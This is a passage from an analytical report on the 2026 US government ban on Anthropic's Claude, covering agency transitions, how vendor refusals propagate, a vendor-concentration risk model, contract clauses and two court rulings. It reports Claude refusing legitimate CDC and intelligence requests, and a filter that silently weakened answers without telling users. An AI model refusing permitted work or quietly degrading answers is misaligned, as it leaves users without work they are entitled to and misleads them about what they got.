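| Commerce | Removed Claude from several offices | Early March | One office lost a planned tool for writing reports |

These agencies could move fast because most of them used Claude as a chatbot or a coding tool, which an administrator can switch off for everyone. But blocking a chatbot doesn't necessarily remove the model from an agency's other software. The Veterans Affairs center that investigates possible cyberattacks used an Andesite AI tool that ran on Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, and suspending Claude for Government may not have affected it. Homeland Security's firewall would have stopped staff from reaching Anthropic's website, but probably not from using a contractor's product that calls Claude on Amazon's computers.

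Officials at Health and Human Services (HHS) seem to have realized this. On March 2, after disabling the chatbot, they told each division's chief information officer to identify which systems depended on Claude and what could replace them, but not to change anything yet. HHS had to ask even though it had given Claude to all its staff only about three months earlier.

Other agencies would have had trouble answering too. FedScoop reviewed the 2025 AI disclosures of 20 agencies and found that roughly half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, a count it called almost certainly too low. Treasury's disclosure didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers were using it to write code.

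### How much work stopped

Treasury offers the best evidence that an agency can replace a vendor painlessly. A spokesman said the engineers' move to other tools had "proceeded easily". Within days they were using Gemini and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and testing Grok. Coding is a favorable case for switching, because the department keeps its code and the next tool can read it.

At the State Department, a person with direct knowledge of StateChat told FedScoop that the ban had shown the department was right to base the chatbot on several models. Employees seem to have had only one model at a time, but the department could swap it without rebuilding the chatbot. Quality may have dropped, because the replacement, GPT-4.1, came out about five months before the Claude model it replaced.

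The Office of Personnel Management said the change should not affect its functions, which is plausible because it was still testing Claude. NASA had more to lose. Its inventory listed two chatbots as running on Claude Sonnet 3.5. One was a pilot at the Goddard Space Flight Center that helped employees edit documents and understand code. The other, for sensitive unclassified files, was planned for the Langley Research Center but had not opened, so NASA's loss was also small.

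The clearest loss was at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after the nuclear weapons stockpile. It sent Anthropic stop-work orders and told teams to "pause work" it funded wherever they were using Anthropic's AI. Stopping projects is much worse than having to change a tool. It is unclear how long the projects were paused.

Contractors had a harder time than most agencies, partly because they couldn't tell which rule applied to them. Hegseth's post barred them from all business with Anthropic, while his formal designation a few days later excluded the company only from work on national security systems. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic says Trump ban puts federal contractor partnerships ‘in jeopardy’*, at least one contractor that built custom applications with Anthropic said it might remove Claude from systems already in use. Another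 company replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray".

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people with a stake in the dispute. Agencies carrying out the president's order had little reason to say that it hurt them. Anthropic was suing, so it documented its own losses much more thoroughly than the government's. The trade associations' members wanted to keep selling products that contained Claude. Still, no agency in the table is known to have stopped a service to the public, and if one had, Anthropic's lawyers would have had good reason to mention it. Most civilian uses of Claude were internal and recent, and staff could go back to working as they had a few months before.

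### The Pentagon's seven months

Before the ban, Pentagon officials expected Claude to be difficult to replace. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites an official who said the military would find it hard to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialized government work. A day later, Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior official who predicted "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Hegseth nevertheless set a six-month deadline on February 27. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude while using it in the war.

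On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, by September 1. Cameron Stanley, the head of the Pentagon's AI office, said on March 17 that it would take more than a month just to start the transition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Capacity reported that users inside the department thought the whole transition could take up to 18 months.

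A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it is simple to swap one model for another. Rewiring everything that people have built around the old model is harder. For example, a Maven workflow might send Claude a day's drone reports and get back a table of vehicles and coordinates, which another program draws on a map. A different model might merge two sightings, reorder the columns or add a sentence of explanation, and the map would then be wrong or blank. For each workflow, engineers would have to rewrite the instructions, run old reports through the new model, compare the results and have somebody approve the change.

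In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". If he and Stanley were both right, the Maven transition began no earlier than mid-April and ended by about early July, so it took at most three months. On October 5 the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the president's post and about five weeks after its own deadline.

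*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, conflicts with Michael's account of Maven. Several people familiar with the matter said the military was still using Claude in the last week of September for research, intelligence and operations against Iran, and multiple sources described Claude as part of Maven. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, who may not have known the current state of every system. But Michael was defending a decision he had helped make, and the Pentagon announced the end of its use of Claude only after the BBC asked. Both accounts could be partly true, because Maven can send data to several models, and some offices may have kept Claude after the main workflows moved.

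The two sides also disagree about whether the change went well. Michael said that it had "been great" and that Maven users liked ChatGPT and Grok. In March, Pentagon staff and contractors had told Reuters that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, according to Air Force Times (2026). Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute was over. These judgments are six months apart, and OpenAI released better models in between, so users may have changed their minds. No one has published a comparison of the two models on Maven's tasks that would settle the question.

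The doubts Toh and Mullins expressed in late October rest partly on March reports about the struggle to remove Claude, which are weak evidence about the autumn. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon adviser, made a more modest point when she told the BBC that the time the Pentagon needed shows that these models "are not just plug and play".

Her reading is mostly right, though the seven months also include delays that had nothing to do with engineering. Staff who expected a settlement had little reason to hurry, and commanders in a war have good reasons not to change a working tool. Few agencies, though, would have a cabinet secretary pushing them or new agreements with several vendors to draw on. Replacing a model built into operations would probably take three to seven months, even with the old model still running in the meantime.

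### The return to civilian agencies

The government-wide ban was in full force for only 27 days, until the court suspended it on March 26. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay. Agencies could then go back to Claude but did not have to. The Pentagon remained free to change vendors. It also had a second designation of Anthropic under a different law, which an appeals court upheld in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

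Officials were soon interested in Anthropic again, largely because of its Mythos model. By mid-April, according to news reports that the court cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off some of its access to Anthropic's services about seven weeks earlier.

By September, officials were contradicting one another in public. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, indicated that Anthropic and the president were "in tune", while Michael said the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). On September 30, Anthropic made Claude for Government, its version for sensitive unclassified work, generally available. The Pentagon announced its own exit five days later. On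 October 27, GSA and Anthropic signed their new discount agreement.

Anthropic's usage figures suggest that the ban did no lasting damage to civilian demand. The twentyfold rise across federal civilian agencies is a poor measure of the recovery, because it covers a year that began before HHS gave Claude to its whole staff. The eightfold rise since February in weekly users of Claude for Government is a better measure, but it covers only one product, and Anthropic hasn't said whether it counted February's users before or after the ban. Neither figure shows which agencies came back. HHS did, since it planned to buy Claude without a competition in October.

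Agencies that had to find substitutes in March may be better protected now than before. Treasury's engineers used at least two other vendors' tools for real work, and if the department kept those tools when Claude became available again, it has a tested fallback that it lacked in February. Agencies that only waited for the ban to end learned much less about using substitutes.

### Withdrawals by vendors

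The government caused its own loss of access to Claude, though Pentagon officials would dispute that. The senior official who spoke to Axios in February accused Anthropic of "forcing our hand". Anthropic did turn down a contract term that the Pentagon considered essential, but its two limits had been in place throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The president then extended the ban to agencies that had no part in the dispute. NASA lost access even though Claude had not refused its requests and Anthropic had not withdrawn the service.

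The case is limited as evidence about refusal because the Pentagon kept Claude for seven months while it built the replacement, and Anthropic had no technical means of turning off the copies on classified systems. Civilian agencies using Anthropic's commercial service have no such protection, so their experience in March is a better guide to a sudden withdrawal.

No vendor's outage or refusal is known to have affected as many US agencies as the president's order. The nearest comparison is the export control order of June 12, which led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day. This cutoff affected far more people than the one in February but harmed each of them less, because customers could return to Anthropic's older models without changing vendor. Mythos users had fewer substitutes. Later that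 month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is the only agency where the model's own refusals are publicly known to have caused trouble. The court found no sign that the agency was unhappy with how Anthropic fixed the problem. The fix was apparently slow, though. The refusals happened in 2025, and an email sent during contract talks in December 2025 or later described the issue as "almost resolved".

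When Fable 5 came back in July, Anthropic had added stricter filters to block the technique that had alarmed the government. If a user tries something similar, the filters switch them to a weaker model. Anthropic admitted that the filters would also catch more harmless requests, according to ITPro. This is the closest known case to a correlated refusal, since one vendor's change applied to every customer of the model. Among government users, the filters are most likely to affect programmers who ask the model to find and fix security flaws in their own agency's software.

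## How would one vendor's refusal spread across government functions?

How far a refusal spreads depends mostly on its cause, which can be the model's training, a filter, a usage policy or a withdrawal. Anthropic's stricter filters on Fable 5 affected every customer of that model, while the 2025 refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) affected a single agency, as far as anyone has reported. Anthropic's two lawsuits provide the best evidence on all four causes, because the company had to explain what it can and can't do to a model the government already holds.

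The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection: training, live safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov, the set of models for national security users, has monitoring that can't block anything and a usage policy with fewer restrictions.

### Training travels with the model

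A trained refusal is part of the model's weights, so every copy has it, whether Amazon or the Pentagon runs the copy, and even on a network with no outside connection.

*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the September ruling in which the D.C. Circuit appeals court sided with the Pentagon, describes two kinds of limits that Anthropic trains into its models. Some are firm bans, such as the one on helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Others come from a "constitution", a set of general principles about matters such as privacy and how to balance being helpful with avoiding harm. A firm ban should produce much the same refusal in every office, but the effect of a general principle is less predictable, and two offices using the same model may get different answers because one explained its purpose better.

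The model version matters as much as the vendor. Anthropic advertises that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information". PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, says the appeals court's record describes Claude refusing government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence, and that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more of this work. Intelligence analysts read about violence every day, so a model tuned for the general public is a poor fit for their work.

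Claude for Government is a separate product from Claude Gov. Anthropic updates it with its latest commercial models, according to the company's answers to public-sector customers. If Anthropic trained a new refusal into its next commercial model, civilian agencies using Claude for Government would get it at about the same time as commercial customers. Claude Gov users would get it only after Anthropic also trained it into a Claude Gov model and the customer accepted that model.

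Before the Pentagon accepted each new Claude model for use, it and outside cloud companies tested the model on prompts that imitated actual work and compared its answers with those of people and other models. Tests like these should catch most trained refusals, because the model doesn't change after approval. But an agency whose application updates automatically may first learn of a new refusal from its own staff.

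### Filters act only where the vendor runs them

A vendor can tighten a filter overnight without training a new model, but only where it operates the filter. Claude Gov came with monitoring software that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic couldn't see the scores, and the software couldn't block a prompt or change the model's behavior. A sudden change to Anthropic's commercial filters would not have affected the Pentagon's classified work.

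Commercial customers have no such protection. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent some biology and cybersecurity questions to a weaker model and told the user so. Fortune (2026) reported that another restriction let Fable 5 answer but made the answer less effective without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. An agency that sent 20,000 requests a day would get about six weakened answers if its requests were typical. Officials can work around an open refusal, but they may never notice a weakened answer, so several offices could rely on such answers without reporting a problem.

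The Pentagon's change of vendor has made filters more important on its classified systems. OpenAI kept control of its filters there, which gives it a limited way to interfere with a model in use. Officials had justified removing Anthropic partly by citing fears of such interference, though Anthropic had no technical way to interfere.

### The CDC's refusals

The public record doesn't show whether training or a filter caused the refusals that Anthropic later fixed for the CDC. The agency was using the general commercial version of Claude, which had both, and the court did not describe the prompts. They were probably about biology, because staff who study dangerous germs have good reason to ask questions that resemble those of someone planning to spread one.

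Other agencies used Claude that year without reporting similar refusals. The Food and Drug Administration's Elsa also ran on Claude, and the agency's reviewers handle some of the same subjects as the CDC. Because both agencies used Claude, the same refusal could have happened at either one, but only to staff who asked that kind of question through a similar setup.

Government lawyers repeatedly cited the incident to defend designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The incident was weak evidence about the Pentagon's own systems, which ran Claude Gov. The district court gave it little weight, because nothing suggested that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even negligent.

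The D.C. Circuit took refusals more seriously a month later. It wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users on "more than one occasion". The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the court also held that training a model to decline certain tasks counts as "manipulating" its design under the procurement law at issue, whatever the company's motive. A refusal in one civilian agency can therefore help the government exclude the vendor from military work, where a different model is in use.

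### Usage policies work through people

A usage policy covers both old and new models, and it binds everyone who has agreed to it, including integrators. But it can't block a prompt, so it stops a task only when a lawyer, a contracting officer or an engineer reads it and decides not to go ahead. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its Pentagon policy and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

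Two customers can also run similar models under different rules. By January 2026, the policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial policy and allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. A change to the commercial policy would not automatically have changed the Pentagon's.

Doubt about a vendor's policy can affect work that the policy allows. During a military operation, an Anthropic executive made a remark to a software supplier. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, took it as questioning Claude's use in the operation. The record before the district court didn't show whether the executive was worried about law, ethics or Claude's abilities. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.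 The D.C. Circuit nevertheless concluded that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

Michael also said that in a December 2025 meeting Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called in real time to ask for one. Anthropic probably saw this as flexibility, but a commander would reasonably worry that the call might go unanswered. Lawyers who aren't sure where a limit lies will tend to hold back borderline uses in every office that has signed the same terms.

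### Withdrawal depends on who holds the model

When a vendor runs the model on its own computers, or a cloud company runs it under the vendor's control, withdrawal can take effect almost at once. In June 2026 the White House gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with the order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

The Pentagon had its own copies of Claude, which Anthropic could not shut off. Michael nevertheless told the district court on March 17 that the company was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from new versions of the model. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

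Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, thought the concern about new versions was enough. At the May hearing, he argued that it hardly mattered whether the court looked at the current model or the one the Pentagon would need next, because AI "three months from now will be totally different", as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reported. He had a point about the long run, because a government with its own copy is safe from a sudden stop but still needs a supplier for the next model. It has time to find one, though, as the Pentagon did.

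Even the president's February order may not have changed what every agency did. Anthropic conceded that it had no evidence that the Social Security Administration, the Federal Reserve Board or the National Endowment for the Arts had helped carry it out.

### The research on monoculture

Most of the theory about sharing one model comes from research on hiring and lending. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), two competing firms screen applicants, each using either its own independent method or a more accurate algorithm available to both. In this model, sharing the algorithm can do harm even without a shock that hurts all its users together, which people already worried about.

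Bommasani and colleagues coined the term "outcome homogenization" for the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. In government, this could happen if a claimant's medical records described an assault in detail and the same model declined to summarize them at the benefits office, the housing office and the veterans' hospital. Each office would see only one awkward file and have someone read it by hand, but the claimant would wait longer at all three.

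Raghavan has since criticized some of these arguments. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be shut out everywhere, and they warn against condemning it by a quick analogy with farming. Their warning is fair for hiring decisions, where a shared algorithm may be better than the scattered judgments it replaces. But the analogy fits a vendor's withdrawal much more closely, because one event can stop many functions in a day.

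### One vendor or four: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A government has 100 equally important functions that use AI. Each vendor independently has a 5% chance per year of a refusal event, defined here as one that stops every function that depends on that vendor.

The government loses an average of 5 functions a year, however it divides its purchases among vendors. With one vendor, it has a 5% chance of losing all 100, which averages to 5. With four vendors that each serve 25 functions, the average is 4 × 5% × 25, which is also 5. Buying from more vendors changes only how the losses are distributed.

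Variance measures that spread. Call the chance of an event p and a vendor's share of the functions s. An event either happens or doesn't, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), here 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. Each event costs the government a share s, which multiplies the variance by s². Independent variances add up, so:

variance of the share lost = p(1 − p) × (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + ...) = p(1 − p) × H

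H is the concentration index. With p fixed, doubling H doubles the variance of the loss from refusals. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the loss.

| Split among vendors | Index (H) | Average loss | Standard deviation | Chance of losing more than half | Chance that at least one function stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
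| One vendor | 1 | 5% | 21.8 points | 5% | 5% |
| Four with 25% each | 0.25 | 5% | 10.9 points | 0.05% | 18.5% |
| Four with 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% | 0.52 | 5% | 15.7 points | 5% | 18.5% |

With four equal vendors, the government loses more than half of its functions only if at least three vendors have events in the same year. The chance of that is 4 × 0.05³ × 0.95 + 0.05⁴, or about 0.05%, roughly once in 2,000 years. The exact threshold matters because the chance of losing half or more, which takes only two vendors, is about 1.4%.

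Disruptions are more frequent with four vendors than with one. The chance that at least one of the four has an event in a given year is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single vendor. Officials might still reasonably prefer four vendors, because losing 100 functions at once would be a crisis and losing 25 would be much less serious. But the officials who have to deal with each disruption will be busier, and the government with four vendors will look less reliable to them.

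The uneven split has the drawbacks of both the single vendor and the even split. The government has a 5% chance of losing more than half of its functions, the same as with one vendor, because the three small vendors have only 30% of the work between them. It also has an 18.5% chance of some disruption, the same as with the even split. The index of 0.52, equivalent to 1.9 equal vendors, suggests a government about halfway to being well diversified. For a government worried about a large loss, whether any vendor has more than half of the work is more informative than the index.

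### When several vendors refuse together

The example assumed that one vendor's trouble makes another's no more likely. Correlation, written r, measures how far that is wrong, from 0 for unrelated events to 1 for vendors that always fail together. If every pair of vendors has the same correlation, each pair adds r times the product of the two shares to the sum, counted once in each direction. All the shares add up to 1, so those products add up to 1 − H, and the formula becomes:

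variance of the share lost = p(1 − p) × [H + r(1 − H)]

With four equal vendors and a correlation of 0.2, the effective index rises from 0.25 to 0.40, the same as for 2.5 independent vendors. At a correlation of 0.5 it is 0.625, the same as for 1.6 independent vendors, and at 1 it is 1, the same as for a single vendor.

Even a low correlation can make a large loss much more likely. Suppose each of four vendors has a 4% chance each year of an event that stops it alone, and there is also a 1% chance of an event that stops all four. Each vendor's total risk is still about 5%, and the correlation between any two is about 0.2. The chance of losing more than half of the functions is about 1%, roughly 20 times the chance with independent vendors. Almost all of that 1% comes from the shared event, so a fifth or sixth vendor would barely help if the same event stopped it too.

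For government buyers, the events most likely to affect several vendors at once are failures at a common cloud host and orders from Washington, such as the September request that both Anthropic and OpenAI hold back new models. Similar training could also lead different vendors' models to refuse similar tasks, but the evidence for this is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations can't be used directly as r, because a model's wrong forecast has little to do with whether its vendor will lose a contract or tighten a filter.

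### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that every event stops all of a vendor's functions, which is true of a withdrawal but of very few other refusals. A new filter on cybersecurity questions might stop a tenth of a vendor's functions, so even a government with a single vendor would lose only 10% of its work. Functions that run on the same model also don't all fail together. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets (2026)* had copies of the same model answer the same forecasting questions and found that their errors had a correlation of about 0.68, ranging from 0.59 for a Llama model to 0.83 for a Mistral one. By the same formula, with H set at one tenth, ten copies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Agencies ask their models different questions, so their refusals should coincide less than these errors did.

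Vendors also differ in risk. If the vendor with 70% of the work has a 2% chance of an event and the three small vendors have a 10% chance each, the average loss is 4.4% of the work. Dividing the work equally would raise the average loss to 8%, because more work would go to the riskier vendors. It would also cut the chance of losing more than half the work from 2% to about 0.15%. A government could sensibly choose either split. There is no good way to estimate these chances, because few events are known and the government itself caused the largest ones. A vendor's risk may also depend on what the government asks of it, as it did for Anthropic.

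The formula leaves out how long a stoppage lasts and whether a fallback could take over the work. It also gives a stopped travel-booking tool the same weight as a stopped targeting system. To apply it, a government would need to know each vendor's share of its functions, which the US inventory mostly doesn't show.

The formula also counts every refusal as a loss, although some people want vendors to be able to refuse an abusive order. If each vendor had a 50% chance of refusing such an order, a government with one vendor could carry it out half the time. With four vendors that decided independently and could each do the job, it would find a willing one about 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Having several vendors protects a benefits office from one vendor's badly written filter, but it also makes it easier for an official with bad intentions to find a vendor that will comply.

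## Can a contract forbid a model to refuse?

A government that objects to a vendor's limits can try to override them in the contract. The Pentagon did this for military AI in January 2026, and GSA proposed something similar for civilian agencies in March. Such terms can cancel a usage policy and oblige a vendor to loosen its filters, but a refusal trained into the model lasts until somebody replaces the model. The Pentagon's attempt set off its dispute with Anthropic, which led to two lawsuits and a ruling for each side.

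### The two limits that Anthropic kept

The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon demanded "all lawful uses" terms before it would add Claude to GenAI.mil. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In a memorandum promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism", he ordered officials to include an "any lawful use" provision in those contracts.

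Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks out a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike itself. From early December to early March, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, traded emails and draft contract language.

Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was about reliability. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude and believed it was not yet dependable enough for work in which a mistake could be so grave. A vendor is well placed to make that judgment, and the objection should no longer apply once a model passes the right tests. His case against mass surveillance was partly practical too, since Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". But it rested mainly on his view that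 the law had not caught up with AI, and a company has no special authority on what the law should be.

Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from knowing how the models fail and were not meant to second-guess its expertise. Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". No test result could settle that objection, so the Pentagon had some reason to doubt that the limits were only technical advice.

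Hegseth told Anthropic's executives on February 24 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were "understandable", but he objected to a vendor having any veto over the Pentagon. Michael made a fuller case in a four-page memorandum on March 2. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that new data from the company could make the model worse over time. He also objected to terms that restricted the Pentagon more than the law did.

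Part of this case applies even if Anthropic means no harm. Officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know beforehand what it will do, and unclear limits make that harder. The Anthropic executive's remark that troubled Michael added to this worry. According to the conservative site RedState, press reports that Anthropic put in the court record identified the operation in question as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argued that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical tool.

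*Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, a Tech Policy Press article, called limits like Anthropic's "reverse regulation" because a private company sets the terms on which public institutions may use a technology. It accepted that such restrictions are generally legal and common, but argued that companies should not use them to settle basic questions of privacy and national security.

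### The ultimatum

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

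Amodei refused publicly on February 26, saying that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the access the Pentagon wanted. The president's ban came the next day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation under two laws on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing that "we are very close here".

The two sides may have been close. In March, the commentator thezvi argued in *AI #158* that both wanted to keep the Pentagon's existing policy on autonomous weapons, and that contract wording would not stop a government with a real national security need. If that is right, the Pentagon cared less about what the limits were than about who had the authority to set them.

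### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Pentagon's terms with other vendors fit this reading. The table compares what each company is known to have agreed for classified work.

| Vendor | Permitted uses | Limits in the contract | Control of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the ban | Those in its Pentagon usage policy | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | None that could block a request |
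| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and no autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | OpenAI |
| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Language against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, without a veto | Google, which must help adjust them on request |
| xAI | Lawful operational use | Unpublished | Unpublished |

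In the three contracts with known limits, the limits cover the same two subjects but differ mainly in what they depend on. OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons follows the law and Pentagon policy, so it loosens if the Pentagon relaxes its policy. Anthropic's limit would have stayed the same, and the company would have had to agree to any exception.

OpenAI also kept control of filters that can block a request, a control Anthropic never had on classified networks. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more, but it can't have objected in general to vendors keeping the power to refuse.

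### GSA's "must not refuse" clause

In March 2026, GSA published *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft standard clause for contracts that buy AI, which was meant to deal with refusals directly. It gave the government a license to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the clause, the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". This rule did not require the vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior.

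A vendor could therefore have complied while leaving every trained refusal in place. It would have had to set aside its usage policy, because the clause overrode any conflicting commercial terms, and probably to switch off filters it had chosen to add. If a benefits officer's request set off a filter on medical topics, GSA could have told the vendor to remove the filter, but the vendor would have had no obligation to the officer if the model itself declined the request.

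GSA did not define "discretionary policies", so it is unclear whether the term would have covered the stricter filters that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in July. Under the March wording, an agency whose programmers kept running into those filters could have called them a breach. Anthropic could have replied that a filter meant to satisfy the government was hardly discretionary.

Several other parts of the draft would have affected refusals:

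- **Responsibility:** The company holding the contract answered for the vendor's compliance. A reseller such as Carahsoft would have been liable for refusals that it had no way to prevent.
- **Routing:** The system had to report when it passed a request from one model to another, and why. Officials would have known when a filter sent their question to a weaker model.
- **Testing:** The government could run its own automated tests on the live system at any time, which could have caught a new refusal before staff relied on the tool.
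- **Notice:** Vendors had seven days to report changes that weakened safety guardrails or made outputs perform worse. The draft did not clearly cover a change that made the model refuse more.
- **Remedy:** The government could suspend the system until the vendor fixed a problem. The draft made contractors pay the costs of shutting a system down only if they had broken its separate rules against ideological bias.

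Suspension is a poor remedy for an office whose model refuses a task, because the office loses the model's help with its other tasks too. The parties could also revise the license section, including the ban on refusals, in each order. A vendor with enough bargaining power could have negotiated the ban away, and a small agency would have struggled to stop it.

GSA removed the "must not refuse" wording when it revised the draft in June. It is unclear whether a final version is in force. The change probably mattered less than it seems, because the March wording did not cover trained refusals. An agency that wants protection from a vendor's filters can still ask for it in its own order.

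### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. The California case concerned Section 3252, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from national security systems. An article in Lawfare traces the law to an attack on the Pentagon's classified networks by a foreign intelligence service, which used malware on a USB drive. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it.

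On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had given it no chance to respond before acting. The government conceded procedural errors in the designation.

Her view of the evidence mattered as much as her reading of the law. The government's whole rationale was Michael's four-page memorandum, which he wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic was challenging. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. That left only "trust" as a reason to single out Anthropic, and the government tied its distrust to the company's criticism in the press.

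Lin found nothing to suggest that Anthropic would sabotage its model, and she thought the government's conduct showed that it did not expect sabotage. She pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, Michael's email of March 4 and the government's later discussions with Anthropic about its Mythos model.

The ruling gave vendors no right to sell to the Pentagon on their own terms. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI vendor, which neither side disputed. A vendor that keeps a usage limit can therefore still lose its contract, but under the ruling the government may not also punish it for defending that limit in public. Lin also rejected one of Anthropic's constitutional claims and ruled for some agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps.

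### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and went directly to the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war.

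Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including some from Catholic theologians, retired military officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google. One, from Thayer, supported the Pentagon. But on September 25 the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

The 2018 Act's definition is broader than Section 3252's. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation, so as to deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate how it works. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned in three steps:

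1. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to decline certain tasks, which manipulates Claude's design.
2. That training stops Claude from doing some of what government users ask, which manipulates its function.
3. The Act covers any person and doesn't require a bad motive, so Anthropic's reasons make no difference.

Katsas had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions". *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode, quotes him as saying that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to RedState, he called the manipulation a "certainty" as well as a risk.

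According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found Anthropic's training of the model and possible future updates to it sufficient, even though the government no longer claimed that the company could alter a model in use.

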